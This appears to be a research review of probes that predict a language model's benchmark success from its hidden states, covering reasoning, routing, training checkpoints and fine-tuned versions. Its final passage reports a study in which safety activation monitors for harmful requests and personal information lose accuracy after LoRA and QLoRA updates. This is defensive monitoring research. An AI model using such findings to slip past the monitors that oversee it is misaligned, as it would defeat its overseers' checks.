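In *Knowing Before Saying*, Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025) asked whether a probe can predict the success of chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three mathematics sets: AQuA (multiple-choice algebra), Olympiad problems and Chinese school exercises. For each model and set, they collected 10,000 training questions and 1,000 test questions, half of which the model had answered correctly. GPT-4o mini graded the training answers, and graduate students graded Llama's test answers. The probe was a neural network with three hidden layers, applied to the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

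Before the model had written anything, the probe was right on 60% to 76% of test questions, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best on Olympiad problems and worst on AQuA. Afzal and colleagues also fitted probes on hidden states from later points in the answer. These were no more useful for Llama on Olympiad problems, where accuracy was 76.4% before the first token and 75.9% after the complete answer. For Mistral on AQuA, accuracy rose from 65% to 80%.

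The balanced test sets make accuracies easy to compare, but they don't match a real benchmark run. Llama solved only 22% of the Olympiad problems in the original set. A probe fitted on equal numbers of successes and failures would tend to predict too high a score on that set and would need recalibration.

### Long answers and missing knowledge

Probes can predict many features of an answer besides its correctness. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trained linear probes on layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which option the model would choose after writing an explanation. When the probe was confident, the system used its prediction. Otherwise, it let the model write its explanation and answer. Across 27 text classification datasets, this reduced the number of passes through the model by 65% on average, and accuracy fell by at most 1.4 points.

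Ashok and May found that the probes were much worse at predicting whether the model's multiple-choice answer would be wrong, with accuracy close to chance. They suggest that a linear probe can detect only what the hidden states already encode well, so it can't identify errors the model would need outside knowledge to recognize.

A model can fail in two ways, which may explain the apparent conflict with the results on trivia. It may have no answer, which Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could detect from the hidden states, or it may have stored a wrong answer as if it were a fact. Mistral 7B, for example, gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and the probe's score for this question was one of the highest among those the model got wrong.

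Lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions also limit how well a probe can predict success, but not enough to explain a result near chance. If a model can answer half the questions and guesses at random among four options on the rest, it gets 62.5% right, and a fifth of its correct answers are guesses. A probe that perfectly separated the questions the model can answer from those it guesses on would still have an AUROC of 0.90.

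Ashok and May also found that their probes were slightly less accurate when the model's answer was longer. The correlation between answer length and correct prediction was about −0.06. Their models wrote brief explanations, so the GPT-OSS results are better evidence about answers thousands of tokens long.

### Controls for wording, length and difficulty

The studies compared their probes with different text-only baselines. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues used embeddings, vectors that a separate model computes from the text. Lugoloobi and colleagues used TF-IDF, which represents a question by its words and gives rare words more weight. Afzal and colleagues used BERT, a small older language model. The table compares some of their results and includes the coding study's length baseline. The figures are AUROCs except in the last two rows, which give accuracy.

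| Questions | Model | Hidden states | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Six models | 0.73–0.83 | 0.83–0.90 |
| Cities, after training on TriviaQA | Six models | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| MATH, majority of five | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench, any of five | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| LiveCodeBench, one attempt | Qwen3-4B | 0.88 | 0.66 (length only) |
| Olympiad problems | Llama 3.1 8B | 76% | 69% |
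| Chinese school exercises | Mistral 7B | 67% | 66% |

Hidden states usually do better, but the margin varies widely. In the last row it is too small to rule out chance, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points. On TriviaQA the text classifier did better for all six models, though it used a more flexible method and embeddings from a strong commercial model. It lost its advantage on city questions, probably because it had learned which trivia topics the model was good at. An evaluator may therefore get an equally good ranking from text alone when new questions closely resemble the training questions.

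Prompt length explains little of the result in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*. Removing the linear effect of length from the hidden states lowered the probe's AUROC only from 0.881 to 0.842, and three nonlinear models given only length did no better than the linear baseline in the table. The study did not test a classifier that takes the task's wording as input.

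Some of the apparent success in predicting correctness could also come from predicting which answers would be cut off. The coding study limited every attempt to 1,024 tokens, and Afzal and colleagues stopped at 512, although Llama's answers to Olympiad problems averaged about 400 tokens. An answer that reaches the limit will usually fail, whatever the model's ability. *Scout Before You Route* (Milios and Pal, 2026) shows that hidden states from the prompt can partly predict how long an answer will be.

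Researchers can check the procedure for mistakes by randomly shuffling the training labels and refitting the probe. The AUROC on correctly labeled test questions should then be about 0.5, and a consistently higher value suggests leakage between training and test data. The coding study did not include this control, though it avoided one common source of leakage by choosing the layer without using the test tasks. The control can't show whether a probe detects the model's ability or the question's difficulty, because shuffling removes the labels' relationship to both.

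Lugoloobi and colleagues studied difficulty directly using about 4,000 AMC problems rated for difficulty based on students' results. From the same hidden states, linear probes predicted the human ratings with a Spearman correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, but the model's own success rate with only 0.40 to 0.64. Part of this gap may come from the labels, because the human ratings draw on large numbers of students, while each success rate for GPT-OSS-20B comes from five answers.

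The probes predicted the model's results better than human difficulty ratings did at all three reasoning settings of GPT-OSS-20B. The hidden states therefore contain information beyond how difficult a question is for humans, though this could still be how difficult it is for language models in general.

### Another model's hidden states

Researchers can test this by predicting one model's results from a different model's hidden states. Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026) did so in *LLM Router* to build a router, a program that sends each question to the most suitable model. They recorded hidden states at the last prompt token in six open-weight models and used each model's states to predict which questions other models would get right. One of their datasets has 14,469 questions from MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), LiveCodeBench and Humanity's Last Exam, with graded answers from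 nine models.

Qwen3.5-122B's hidden states best predicted the results of nearly every model, including closed ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 (AUROC 0.86) and GPT-5.4 (0.85). This suggests that the main signal is not specific to each model, because if it were, a model's own hidden states should predict its results best.

| Model whose success is predicted | From its own hidden states | From those of Qwen3.5-122B |
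|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Nano 30B | 0.750 | 0.883 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.826 | 0.886 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.804 | 0.862 |
| Nemotron Super 120B | 0.856 | 0.877 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 0.890 | 0.892 |

GPT-OSS-20B's hidden states predicted the results of Qwen3.5-35B better (0.845) than its own (0.826). Varshney and colleagues link the Qwen models' advantage to their hidden states, which spread information over more dimensions and place right and wrong answers further apart. In any case, much of what these probes use is a property of the question that a stronger model represents more clearly.

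The shared signal goes beyond simple features of the text. On this dataset, the router's network, which uses the hidden states, had an average AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the best text-only method. Both figures partly reflect the ability to tell the benchmarks apart, since Humanity's Last Exam is much harder than MMLU-Pro. Both approaches predicted poorly when the researchers removed every Humanity's Last Exam question from training and tested only on that exam. The network's AUROC was then 0.64, and no text-only method exceeded 0.56.

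Milios and Pal found more evidence of a shared signal. They predicted the success and answer length of larger models, including GPT-OSS-120B, from the hidden states of Qwen3-4B, which was given only the question. Answer length depended mostly on the problem. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, differences between problems accounted for 92% to 96% of the variance in each model's answer length, and the lengths of other models' answers explained 67% to 88%. Their router, which uses these predictions to choose a cheap model that is likely to succeed, saved no more money when a 14-billion-parameter model processed the question than when a 1.7-billion-parameter model did.

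A model's own hidden states may still contain information about its particular weaknesses that another model's states lack, even if they represent general difficulty less clearly. To measure how much this information helps, researchers would have to predict success from both models' states together and compare the results with predictions from the stronger model's states alone.

### Why a shared signal can't separate fine-tuned versions

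A shared signal is enough for ranking questions, but it can't show which of two fine-tuned versions is better. As a formula, the success rate of version v on question q combines difficulty, overall ability and particular strengths:

s(v, q) = d(q) + a(v) + r(v, q)

Here d(q) is how easy the question is for all versions, a(v) is the version's overall advantage, and r(v, q) averages to zero over the benchmark. The benchmark scores of versions v and u differ by a(v) − a(u), because d(q) is the same for both. A probe that measured only d(q) would therefore predict the same score for every version.

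A probe on another model's hidden states always has this problem, because those states don't depend on which version will answer. If Qwen3.5-122B reads the question, the prediction is the same for every version. Varshney and colleagues get different predictions for different models only because they train a separate output for each one, using its graded answers to about 12,000 questions. Adding a new fine-tuned version this way would require grading its answers too.

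The versions' own hidden states do differ, so a frozen probe can give each version a different score. For a linear probe without the final logistic step, the average prediction over a benchmark equals the prediction for the average hidden state. The predicted difference between two versions is therefore

w · (h̄(v) − h̄(u))

where h̄ is a version's average hidden state over the benchmark's questions. But a probe fitted on one model has learned its weights w only from differences between questions. Fine-tuning might move the average hidden state along w without changing the success rate, or raise the success rate while moving the hidden states in a direction that w ignores. A high AUROC on the original model can't rule out either case.

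## Following one model through training

A developer who trains a language model for weeks wants to know during that time whether it is getting better at mathematics or code. Training loss, which measures how well the model predicts its training text, is available at every step but doesn't always follow benchmark results. In a study from April 2026, revised in November, Liu and colleagues proposed replacing most benchmark runs during training with a probe. The developer fits the probe once, on an early checkpoint, and applies it unchanged to later ones. This is an easy test for the probe, because checkpoints from one run are much more alike than separately trained models.

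The main experiments used eight checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 base model, from 200,000 training steps to the end of training. They covered six benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), GSM8K, MATH, BBH (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks), and two sets of short Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP. Most prompts began with worked examples, such as eight for GSM8K and four for MATH, because a base model has not been trained to follow instructions.

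### The target and the four predictors

The probes predict the model's success rate on each question, estimated from several sampled answers. Liu and colleagues report the mean squared error of these predictions, but their main measure is AUROC. To calculate it, they count a question as a success if at least half of the sampled answers are correct. This makes the labels less reliable for questions with success rates near the threshold. With eight answers per question, a question with a true success rate of 40% would count as a success about 41% of the time.

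The probe they recommend is a small transformer that takes in hidden states from all 32 layers of the language model. It can combine information from different depths and use how a hidden state changes from layer to layer. They call it the Submodel, though "multi-layer probe" is more descriptive.

Their other design uses low-rank adapters, known as LoRA. An adapter leaves a weight matrix W of the language model in place and adds a trained correction,

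W + BA

where B and A are thin matrices with few numbers to fit. Training adjusts these corrections until the adapted model predicts the success rate. To apply the probe to a later checkpoint, the developer adds the same corrections to that checkpoint's weights.

The study compares both designs with two simpler baselines. The linear baseline fits a separate linear regression at each of the 32 layers and averages their predictions. The loss baseline uses only the model's loss L on each question's prompt and predicts a success rate of a + bL, with a and b fitted by least squares.

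### Results at 800,000 steps

For the checkpoint at 800,000 steps, Liu and colleagues trained each predictor on some questions and tested it on others. The figures are AUROCs except in the last row.

| Benchmark | Loss | Linear | Adapter | Multi-layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.78 |
| MATH | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| BBH | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
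| HumanEval | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| MBPP | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Average | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.676 | 0.789 |
| Mean squared error | 0.150 | 0.141 | 0.134 | 0.105 |

The multi-layer probe did best on every benchmark. Its predictions for single questions were still rough, with a mean squared error of 0.105, or a typical miss of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1. At most 0.03 of the 0.105 can come from noise in the labels, which were based on eight answers. Much of the error can cancel out when the predictions are averaged into a benchmark score. The probe's predicted score was off by 1.6 points on MMLU and 2.6 on HumanEval, in both cases less than the error from grading a 2% sample of the questions.

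BBH combines many kinds of puzzle, so the probe's high AUROC there may come partly from detecting which kind a question is. The linear and adapter probes also did best on BBH, which fits this explanation.

Liu and colleagues attribute the probe's weak result on MMLU to a shortage of training data, because they used only 10,000 of the nearly 100,000 available questions. That can't be the whole reason, because the probe did better on MATH, where they used fewer questions, and on HumanEval, which has only 164 problems to divide between training and testing. Lucky guesses on MMLU's multiple-choice questions probably also contribute.

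They also take the loss baseline's poor result as evidence that training loss can't track a model's ability to reason. But their experiment compares losses on different questions within one checkpoint, so it shows only that a model may fail a question whose wording it predicts easily. Testing whether scores rise as training loss falls would require comparing checkpoints.

### Why the linear probe did so badly

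An average AUROC of 0.581 is surprisingly low for a linear probe. Liu and colleagues conclude that the relation between hidden states and success is highly non-linear, but other studies make this doubtful.

Base models seem harder to predict than instruction-tuned ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, Lugoloobi and colleagues' linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.77 on MATH and 0.67 on GSM8K for the base model, compared with 0.84 and 0.78 for the instruction-tuned version. But both AUROCs for the base model are far above the linear baseline's 0.47 and 0.50 on OLMo 3, and the one for MATH is about the same as the multi-layer probe's.

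More flexible probes have brought little or no improvement elsewhere. When Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced the linear probe for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a two-layer neural network, the probe's AUROC on MATH hardly changed. *Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) made a similar comparison for probes that detect misconceptions from hidden states. The neural network was worse than the linear probe in 11 of 12 comparisons with 565 examples. It was better in all 12 with 15,384 examples, but by at most 0.032 in macro-F1, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1 that gives every category equal weight.

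In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (2026), a logistic regression on activations at the last prompt token achieved an AUROC of 0.93 in predicting whether the model would correctly solve arithmetic problems written in digits. Such problems are much more uniform than a general benchmark, so this result shows only that a linear probe can work very well on some tasks.

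The difference in how the procedures use layers probably matters more. Lugoloobi and colleagues kept the layer, token position and penalty that did best on validation questions, while the linear baseline in the OLMo 3 experiments weights all layers equally. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that early layers generally predict success poorly, so averaging over all layers dilutes the signal from the useful ones.

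Dilution can't explain everything, though. When Liu and colleagues trained multi-layer probes on only the first eight layers of OLMo 3, the average AUROC was 0.70. It was 0.77 with the first sixteen layers and 0.79 with all 32. Even the first quarter of the network therefore contains more information about success than the linear baseline extracted from the whole network.

Overfitting is another possibility, but the linear baseline's errors on MATH don't suggest a severe case. Its mean squared error was 0.0406, close to the 0.0399 of the loss baseline, which has only two fitted constants. The linear baseline's predictions seem to have varied too little to be useful, or to have varied with something other than the MATH scores.

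A fair test of non-linearity would compare the multi-layer probe with a penalized linear probe on the best single layer of the same OLMo 3 checkpoint. Until someone runs this comparison, the 0.21 gap between the two AUROCs is weak evidence for the more complex design, because part of the gap may come from a poor baseline.

In the experiment with fewer layers, Liu and colleagues kept the lower layers and removed the upper ones. The result supports stopping the reading pass halfway through the network, which would save about half its computation but lower AUROC by 0.02. It does not support their suggestion of storing hidden states only from the upper layers.

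### From early checkpoints to late ones

Liu and colleagues tested frozen probes by fitting a probe on each checkpoint and applying it to all the later ones. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the six benchmarks for four of the multi-layer probes.

| Probe fitted at | Same checkpoint | 800,000 steps | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 steps | 0.764 | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| 400,000 steps | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.766 |
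| 800,000 steps | 0.789 | 0.789 | 0.773 |
| 1,400,000 steps | 0.771 | – | 0.778 |

The oldest probe ranked questions for the last checkpoint almost as well as the newest probe, with an AUROC 0.027 lower. The adapter probe fitted at 200,000 steps deteriorated much more, from an AUROC of 0.674 on that checkpoint to 0.568 on the last. Liu and colleagues explain that an adapter corrects particular weights, so it becomes outdated as training changes them.

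A probe's age mattered more on some benchmarks than on others. On the last checkpoint, the oldest probe's AUROC was 0.06 lower than the newest probe's on MBPP, but the two were nearly equal on BBH. On HumanEval, the oldest probe's AUROC fell from 0.93 on the checkpoint it was fitted on to 0.78 at one million steps, then rose to 0.87. A probe fitted at one million steps reached only 0.80 there, so most of the dip came from the answers or labels at that checkpoint, not from the probe's age. HumanEval's test set is also small enough for chance to cause large variations.

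Results were similar for the larger OLMo 3 base model, which has 32 billion parameters. A probe fitted at 100,000 steps had an average AUROC of 0.747 on the checkpoint at 656,000 steps, compared with 0.757 for a probe fitted at 600,000 steps.

These AUROCs measure ranking within one checkpoint, so they can't show whether a probe detected an overall improvement. For a developer following a training run, a comparison of predicted and actual scores at each checkpoint would be more important.

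Squared error is more informative here because it increases when predictions are systematically too high or too low. Liu and colleagues report it for Apertus-8B, an open 8-billion-parameter model from Swiss research institutions.

| Apertus checkpoint (steps) | Probe frozen at 400,000 | Refitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| 1,194,000 | 0.082 | 0.082 |
| 1,670,000 | 0.092 | 0.086 |
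| 2,000,000 | 0.108 | 0.095 |
| 2,400,000 | 0.123 | 0.103 |
| 2,627,000 | 0.138 | 0.109 |

The frozen probe was as good as a refitted one up to about 1.2 million steps and then fell steadily behind. By the last checkpoint, its error was 26% larger than the refitted probe's. Newer frozen probes were not always more accurate. One frozen at 1,194,000 steps had an error of 0.160 on the last checkpoint, higher than the probe from 400,000 steps. Even the refitted probes had larger errors late in training, perhaps because success rates varied more between questions as the model improved.

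The effect of the extra errors on the predicted benchmark score depends on their direction, which squared error doesn't measure. At the last checkpoint, the frozen probe's squared error is 0.029 higher than the refitted probe's. If a constant shift in the predictions caused all of this difference, and the refitted probe was right on average, the predicted score would be about 17 points off (the square root of 0.029 is 0.17). If the extra errors went equally in both directions, the predicted score could still be exact.

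### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Liu and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment on training checkpoints of OLMo 3's Instruct and Think versions, and added two harder benchmarks, AIME and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They fitted new probes for each version. They did not apply a probe fitted on the base model to Instruct or Think in these experiments.

The table gives AUROCs on the last checkpoint tested for each version. The "early" probe was fitted on the first checkpoint and then frozen, and the "refitted" probe was fitted on the last.

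| Benchmark | Instruct, early | Instruct, refitted | Think, early | Think, refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| GSM8K | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| MATH | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| BBH | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| HumanEval | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| MBPP | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| AIME | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPQA | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
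| Average | 0.742 | 0.729 | 0.751 | 0.745 |

Within these shorter training phases, the early probes did at least as well at ranking, on average, as the refitted ones. The averages for Think are lower here than the study's, which are between 0.78 and 0.81, because the study leaves AIME and GPQA out of its overall figures for Think but includes them for Instruct.

Success was about as predictable for Think, which writes long reasoning, as for Instruct. But Lugoloobi and colleagues found that when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer, its success became harder to predict on AMC problems and GSM8K, though not on MATH. Comparing Think with Instruct isolates the effect of reasoning length less well, because the two models were also trained differently.

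Liu and colleagues were surprised that the probes worked at all on AIME and GPQA, and suggest that further research might make it possible to score models on tests like AIME without generating answers. The evidence so far is thin. They mention an AUROC above 0.75 on AIME for Instruct, but only one of the ten combinations of training and test checkpoint did that well. The others ranged from 0.62 to 0.73, and one year's AIME has only 30 problems. On GPQA, two combinations fell to about 0.54.

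### Time saved and time spent

Liu and colleagues needed 0.78 hours to benchmark an OLMo 3 base checkpoint by having the model generate answers, and 0.05 hours with a probe, which made the probe 15.6 times as fast. It was 61.4 times as fast for the Instruct model and 231.8 times as fast for the Think model, because those models write longer answers.

These ratios leave out the cost of preparing the probe. The total time for N evaluations is

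T = T₀ + N × t

where t is the time per evaluation and T₀ is the time for grading training answers and fitting the probe. T₀ is zero for ordinary benchmark runs.

| | Base | Instruct | Think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting graded answers | 5.9 h | 35.5 h | 112 h |
| Training the probe | 2.5 h | 2.6 h | 2.6 h |
| Speed-up per checkpoint | 15.6× | 61.4× | 231.8× |
| Evaluations needed to save time | 12 | 11 | 9 |

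The study gives the last figure for Instruct and Think. For the base model, the times above give 11.5, which is 8.4 hours of preparation divided by 0.73 hours saved per checkpoint. The speed-up is much larger for Think than for the base model, but the probe makes up for its preparation time only slightly sooner because long answers also make the training labels slow to produce.

Over 50 base checkpoints, generating answers would take 39 hours and the probe 10.9 hours including preparation, an overall speed-up of 3.6 times. This assumes the developer never refits the probe. Each refit takes as long as about 11 ordinary benchmark runs, so a developer who refitted after every ten checkpoints would save no time. Calibration checks also reduce the savings, because each one requires graded answers from a new checkpoint.

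Training the probe on less data would reduce the preparation. With a fifth of the data, its AUROC stayed at 0.78 on MATH and fell from 0.92 to 0.89 on HumanEval. It fell more on BBH, from 0.80 to 0.74, and on MBPP, from 0.78 to 0.63, though Liu and colleagues call the decline slight.

### The damaged checkpoints

The clearest evidence about predicted scores comes from the OLMo 3 checkpoint that Liu and colleagues damaged with random noise.

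| Version | Actual score | Predicted score | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.498 | 0.516 | +0.018 |
| Weaker noise | 0.459 | 0.504 | +0.045 |
| Stronger noise | 0.292 | 0.456 | +0.164 |

The predicted order is right, and the correlation between predicted and actual scores is above 0.99. R², which also penalizes errors in the size of the scores, gives a very different result. The mean actual score is 0.416, so

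SSE = 0.018² + 0.045² + 0.164² = 0.0292

SST = 0.082² + 0.043² + 0.124² = 0.0239

R² = 1 − 0.0292 / 0.0239 ≈ −0.22

Guessing 0.416 for all three versions would have produced a smaller squared error than the probe. The predictions also moved much less than the actual scores:

(0.516 − 0.456) / (0.498 − 0.292) = 0.060 / 0.206 ≈ 0.29

We calculated the correlation, R² and this ratio from three points, far too few to estimate how well such a probe would do in general. Liu and colleagues don't report these figures.

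A developer would normally know the undamaged checkpoint's actual score and could use the probe only to predict the change from that score. The predictions for the two damaged versions would then be 0.486 and 0.438. This removes the initial error of 1.8 points, but R² over the three versions rises only to 0.08 because the predicted drop is still far too small. For the weaker noise, the adjusted prediction is off by 2.7 points, compared with 4.5 for the probe's original prediction and 3.9 for repeating the undamaged score.

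### Is the mapping invariant?

Liu and colleagues conclude from the transfer between checkpoints that the mapping from hidden states to success is an "invariant property of the model architecture, independent of specific weight values". If so, a probe fitted on the undamaged checkpoint should also predict success rates accurately for the damaged ones, which differ only in their weights. The probe still ranked questions well after the noise was added, but its predicted scores were no longer accurate.

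Random noise is an artificial change. It may push hidden states into regions that no probe was trained on, while ordinary training changes them more smoothly. A frozen probe might therefore track real progress better than it tracked the damage from noise. The Apertus results weaken this argument, because the frozen probe's squared error grew faster than a refitted probe's during normal training. They don't show how much of that growth came from errors in the predicted average score.

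A model can also change a lot internally while AUROC stays steady. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, reports that the accuracy of standard linear probes levels off within the first few thousand steps of pretraining. To detect later changes, he measures how much noise he can add to the hidden states before a probe's accuracy collapses. He finds that the properties underlying this measure keep changing long after accuracy levels off.

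Testing the claim about architecture would require a different experiment, because the study only transfers probes between checkpoints of the same training run. Those checkpoints inherit the same arrangement of information from their common starting weights. Two models with the same architecture but different random starting weights generally store similar information along different directions, so a frozen probe would probably fail if moved between them. The transfer results support the narrower conclusion that a multi-layer probe keeps ranking questions well for a long time within one run.

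The three pairs of predicted and actual scores from the damage experiment lie almost exactly on a straight line, so a developer who knew that line might be able to correct the predictions by rescaling them. Fitting the line requires actual benchmark scores from at least two versions of the model that clearly differ in ability. A line fitted to scores from models with randomly damaged weights might also have the wrong slope for a model that is improving through training.

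## Applying a predictor to fine-tuned versions of a model

A company that fine-tunes one base model for twenty customers has twenty models to score. Fitting one probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to every version would take the least work. Frozen probes still ranked questions well across checkpoints of a single training run, but fine-tuning can change a model in other ways, such as adding knowledge, altering the form of its answers, or training it to reason at length. To help the company choose between versions, the probe must also accurately predict the differences between their scores.

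### Three conditions for transfer

For a question q, a linear probe fitted on the base model predicts a success rate of

p(q) = w · h(q) + b

Fine-tuning moves the hidden state from h(q) to h(q) + d(q). The frozen probe keeps its old weights, so its new prediction is

w · (h(q) + d(q)) + b = p(q) + w · d(q)

Only movement along w changes the prediction. The hidden state can move any distance perpendicular to w without any effect. Averaged over the benchmark, the predicted score changes by w · d̄, where d̄ is the average movement. If the actual score changes by Δ, and the predicted score for the base model was right, then

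error in the new predicted score = w · d̄ − Δ

The ranking of questions depends instead on how much w · d(q) varies from one question to another.

For w · d̄ to match Δ reliably, three conditions have to hold.

1. The two models use compatible coordinates. Suppose fine-tuning rotated every hidden state, turning h into Rh, and the later layers undid the rotation. The model would give the same answers as before, but the frozen probe would compute w · Rh instead of w · h, and its predictions could be far off. A refitted probe with weights Rw would restore them, because rotating both vectors leaves their product unchanged.
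2. The same hidden state still goes with the same success rate. This can fail if training changes only the layers above the one the probe uses. The hidden states at the probe's layer are then identical, so the prediction can't change, whatever happens to the model's accuracy.
3. The change in accuracy shows while the model reads the question. A model may improve because it checks its written working more carefully, which need not affect the hidden states at the end of the prompt. If those states stay the same, no probe on them can predict the gain, not even one trained on many versions.

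### A correct ranking with the wrong average

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions in four equal groups, and a probe's predictions for the base model were exactly right. Fine-tuning raises the actual score by 16 points but moves the hidden states only far enough along w to add 2 points to each prediction.

| Questions | Base model, actual | Fine-tuned, actual | Fine-tuned, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
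| Hardest 250 | 20% | 40% | 22% |
| Next 250 | 40% | 60% | 42% |
| Next 250 | 60% | 75% | 62% |
| Easiest 250 | 80% | 89% | 82% |
| All 1,000 | 50% | 66% | 52% |

The frozen probe still puts the groups in the right order, but its predicted score is 14 points too low.

An evaluator can correct the average with a small graded sample:

corrected score = average prediction on all questions + (share correct in the sample − average prediction in the sample)

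Suppose the fine-tuned model answers 100 randomly chosen questions once each and gets 64 right, while the probe's average prediction for those questions is 51%. The predictions are 13 points too low on the sample, so the corrected score is 52 + 13 = 65%, one point below the true score.

The probe contributes little to this result. In the example, the corrected score has a standard error of about 4.4 points, compared with 4.7 points from the same 100 grades without the probe. Grading about 16 more answers would reduce the error by the same amount. Most of the uncertainty comes from chance in individual right-or-wrong grades, which no probe can predict.

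An evaluator who already has the base model's success rates on these questions could use them instead of the probe's predictions. In this example, those rates differ from the predictions by a constant 2 points, so the corrected score would be the same. The probe is more useful if one correction works for many versions, but that requires its error to be the same on all of them.

### The missing direct test

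A direct test would fit a probe on some fine-tuned versions of a model, predict the benchmark scores of held-out versions from their hidden states on the questions alone, and report R² across those held-out versions. A brief search found no published study that does this, though one may exist.

The closest result comes from *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026), which uses different inputs. It predicts each finished model's MMLU score from 14 properties of the training data and 10 measurements taken during the first 100 training steps. Its data came from more than 1,300 LoRA fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On 370 held-out runs, R² was 0.99 and the typical error was 1.47 points.

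The high R² depends on a wide spread of scores. The errors and R² values that Luo and colleagues report for weaker methods imply that the scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points. If the scores of a company's versions had a standard deviation of only 1.5 points, the same typical error would give an R² of about 0.04. Luo and colleagues also trained new predictors for two other base models, using fewer runs. The typical error was 5.0 points for Llama 3 8B (R² of 0.86) and 3.8 points for Qwen2-0.5B (R² of 0.91).

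### Knowledge about named entities

Early evidence suggests that a prediction made before any decoding can respond to fine-tuning. *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token* (Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces KEEN, a probe that estimates how much a model knows about a named entity, such as a person or place. The model reads "This document describes" followed by the name, without a question. KEEN averages the model's hidden states at the last token of the name over three layers, about three quarters of the way up the network, then uses a weighted sum and a logistic function to turn the result into a predicted accuracy.

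KEEN's training and test sets covered 3,472 entities, with an average of 5.3 questions each and no entity in both sets. Across six models, the correlation between predicted and actual accuracy per entity was 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.25 to 0.32 between Wikipedia page views and actual accuracy. Because R² can't exceed the squared correlation, KEEN accounted for at most 34% to 46% of the variation between entities. Some of the remaining variation is noise, since five questions measure a model's knowledge of an entity only roughly.

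When Gottesman and Geva trained LLaMA 2 on Wikipedia articles about certain entities, KEEN's scores for those entities rose, while its scores for others tended to fall. The rise is in the expected direction, but predicting a benchmark score also requires getting the size of the change right. Repeated exposure to a name could raise KEEN's score by making the name more familiar to the model, even if it learned few of the facts in the test questions.

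Factual knowledge is also well suited to input-only prediction. Gottesman and Geva chose their inputs because earlier research had found that models gather many facts about an entity at the position of its name. New facts can therefore show up in a model's internal states before it answers, but better reasoning may not.

### Frozen and refitted probes

*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) compared frozen and refitted probes on public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. Between checkpoints, the model was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded good code, but the test prompts were unrelated to code. Each prompt contained a list of names paired with one-word tasks, then filler text, then a question about which task belonged to one of the names. The probe had to pick the right task from the hidden state at the last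 token.

A probe fitted before the reinforcement learning was right on 86.4% of test prompts at the start but only 71.4% by the last checkpoint. A probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 79.2%. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, so some of the information was still in the model's internal states but no longer matched the original probe's weights. The remaining loss is less certain, because refitted probes showed no clear trend in another series of measurements on the same training run.

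These probes identify the correct answer but don't predict whether the model will give it. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a probe on Pythia-1.4B, a small older model, picked the right task on 95% of the prompts the model got wrong. Such a probe could stay accurate even if the model's score fell sharply. The reinforcement learning experiment is evidence about how quickly a frozen probe goes out of date, but it did not test predictions of whether the model would succeed.

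*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) reports a broader test with safety labels. Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to detect four things in a prompt, such as a harmful request or personal information, and applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update. Some updates quantized the model, storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. The others trained adapters, in one case on a quantized model (QLoRA).

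| Update | Median change in AUROC | Probes that lost at least 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization | −0.002 to −0.006 | 2% |
| LoRA | −0.037 | 43% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 54% |

The losses depended heavily on the label. Across all updates, 57% of the probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 AUROC, compared with 8% of those that separated unsafe requests from safe ones with similar wording. Good transfer for one label is therefore weak evidence that probes for another label, such as success on a benchmark, will transfer well. In 42 cases where Duan retrained the probe on the updated model, it typically regained 98% of the lost AUROC, so fine-tuning had mostly moved the information rather than removed it.

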